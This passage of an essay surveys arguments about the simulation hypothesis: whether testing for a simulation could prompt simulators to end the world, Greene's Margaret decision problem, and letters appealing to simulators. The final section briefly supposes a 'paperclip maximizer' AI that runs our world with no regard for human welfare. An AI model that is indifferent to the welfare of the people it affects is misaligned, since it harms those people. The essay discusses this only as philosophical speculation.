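In his view, arguing about simulations is safe because unsimulated people would have the same arguments. Bostrom agrees, and would also rather not run a test that could show whether we are simulated, though he doubts anyone could design one. Turchin and colleagues likewise think that undeniable glitches could lead simulators to end the world, but that philosophical speculation would not.

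They also describe a test that somebody has already carried out. Cosmic radiation sometimes causes errors in computer memory. If our computers' errors came from radiation in the simulator's world, moving a computer underground should not change its error rate. The error rate fell considerably in a shielded bunker, so the errors seem to come from radiation in our own world. We would expect this result both in the base world and in any simulation with reasonably accurate physics.

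Scott Alexander's essay *Don't Fear The Simulators* replies to Greene's 2019 *New York Times* column, which warned against testing whether we live in a simulation. Alexander argues that simulators who would notice a successful experiment must be watching us closely, so they would also have seen the column and had time to fake the result. He adds that they have probably simulated many civilisations that thought of such tests, and would be unlikely to destroy each one rather than fix the problem.

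This argument is persuasive if the simulators are paying attention. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests that they might be like a graduate student who runs thousands of simulations and looks at the results days later. Such a simulator wouldn't stop the simulation when we found the grid, but might discard the results afterwards, when it would make no difference to us. The dangerous case is in between, where an automatic check is programmed to stop the simulation but not to hide the evidence. Simulators might also restore a saved state and correct the error, but another commenter observes that this doesn't help you much if the saved state is from before you were born.

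Critics of Greene also argue that simulators may want to see what happens when people learn they are simulated, especially if the simulators suspect that they are simulated themselves. They might then end worlds whose inhabitants never try to find out. If we take precautions against every such possibility, we have a reason both to run the experiment and to avoid it.

#### Simulations inside simulations

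Alexander takes more seriously the danger that running our own simulations would use too much of the simulators' computing power. If every simulated civilisation could run more simulations, the demand for computing power would keep growing, and the easiest solution would be to end any simulation whose inhabitants try to run their own.

Greene explores the resulting decision through the example of Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program, and otherwise lets her live out a natural life. Running the program is worth 1 to Margaret if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

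If Margaret expects to run the program, she should think that the original Margaret ran it too, and that she herself is almost certainly one of the simulations, so running it would kill her. But if she expects not to run it, she should think that the original didn't either, so there are no simulations and running it would be safe. Some causal decision theorists conclude that neither choice is stable. Evidential decision theory recommends not running it, because running it would be evidence that she is in a simulation. Not running it is also the better policy if the simulated Margarets' losses count, since running it would gain one Margaret 1 and lose millions of others 1 each.

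Greene extends the example to civilisations. If rational people everywhere refuse to simulate their ancestors, no such simulations exist, and we should believe that we live in the base world. But this conclusion holds only if nearly everyone with the technology refuses, because a few reckless or indifferent simulators could still create most of the people in our position. So Margaret's reasoning is a stronger reason not to run the program than to believe that nobody else has run it.

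### Appealing to the simulators

Some people have tried to influence the simulators directly. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter from 2025, asks the kind of AI that *Our Reality* describes to keep our world running. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggests pausing AI development for a while, since the simulator would have to wait for its results. But the simulator could skip the pause, or abandon our simulation and use the computers for a civilisation that finishes sooner.

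The critic who replied to Alexander's forecast allows that we might be in a simulation, but objects that an appeal to the simulators can work only if they are listening to us and are willing to change their plans because of what we say. If there is a 50% chance that we are simulated, a 10% chance that our simulators would read the appeal, and a 10% chance that it would persuade them if they read it, the appeal has a 0.5% chance of working. The critic also doubts that simulators who cared about our welfare would have put us in this world.

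A letter to the simulator might do harm, so a 0.5% chance isn't enough on its own to justify writing one. A simulator that wants to know how unsimulated people behave may regard a civilisation that spends its time pleading with simulators as a failed experiment. If unsimulated people would write such letters too, ours wouldn't damage the experiment, but the simulator would learn nothing unexpected from it. The appeal therefore works only on a simulator that cares what we want or learns something from the letter, and the paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality* doesn't care about our welfare.
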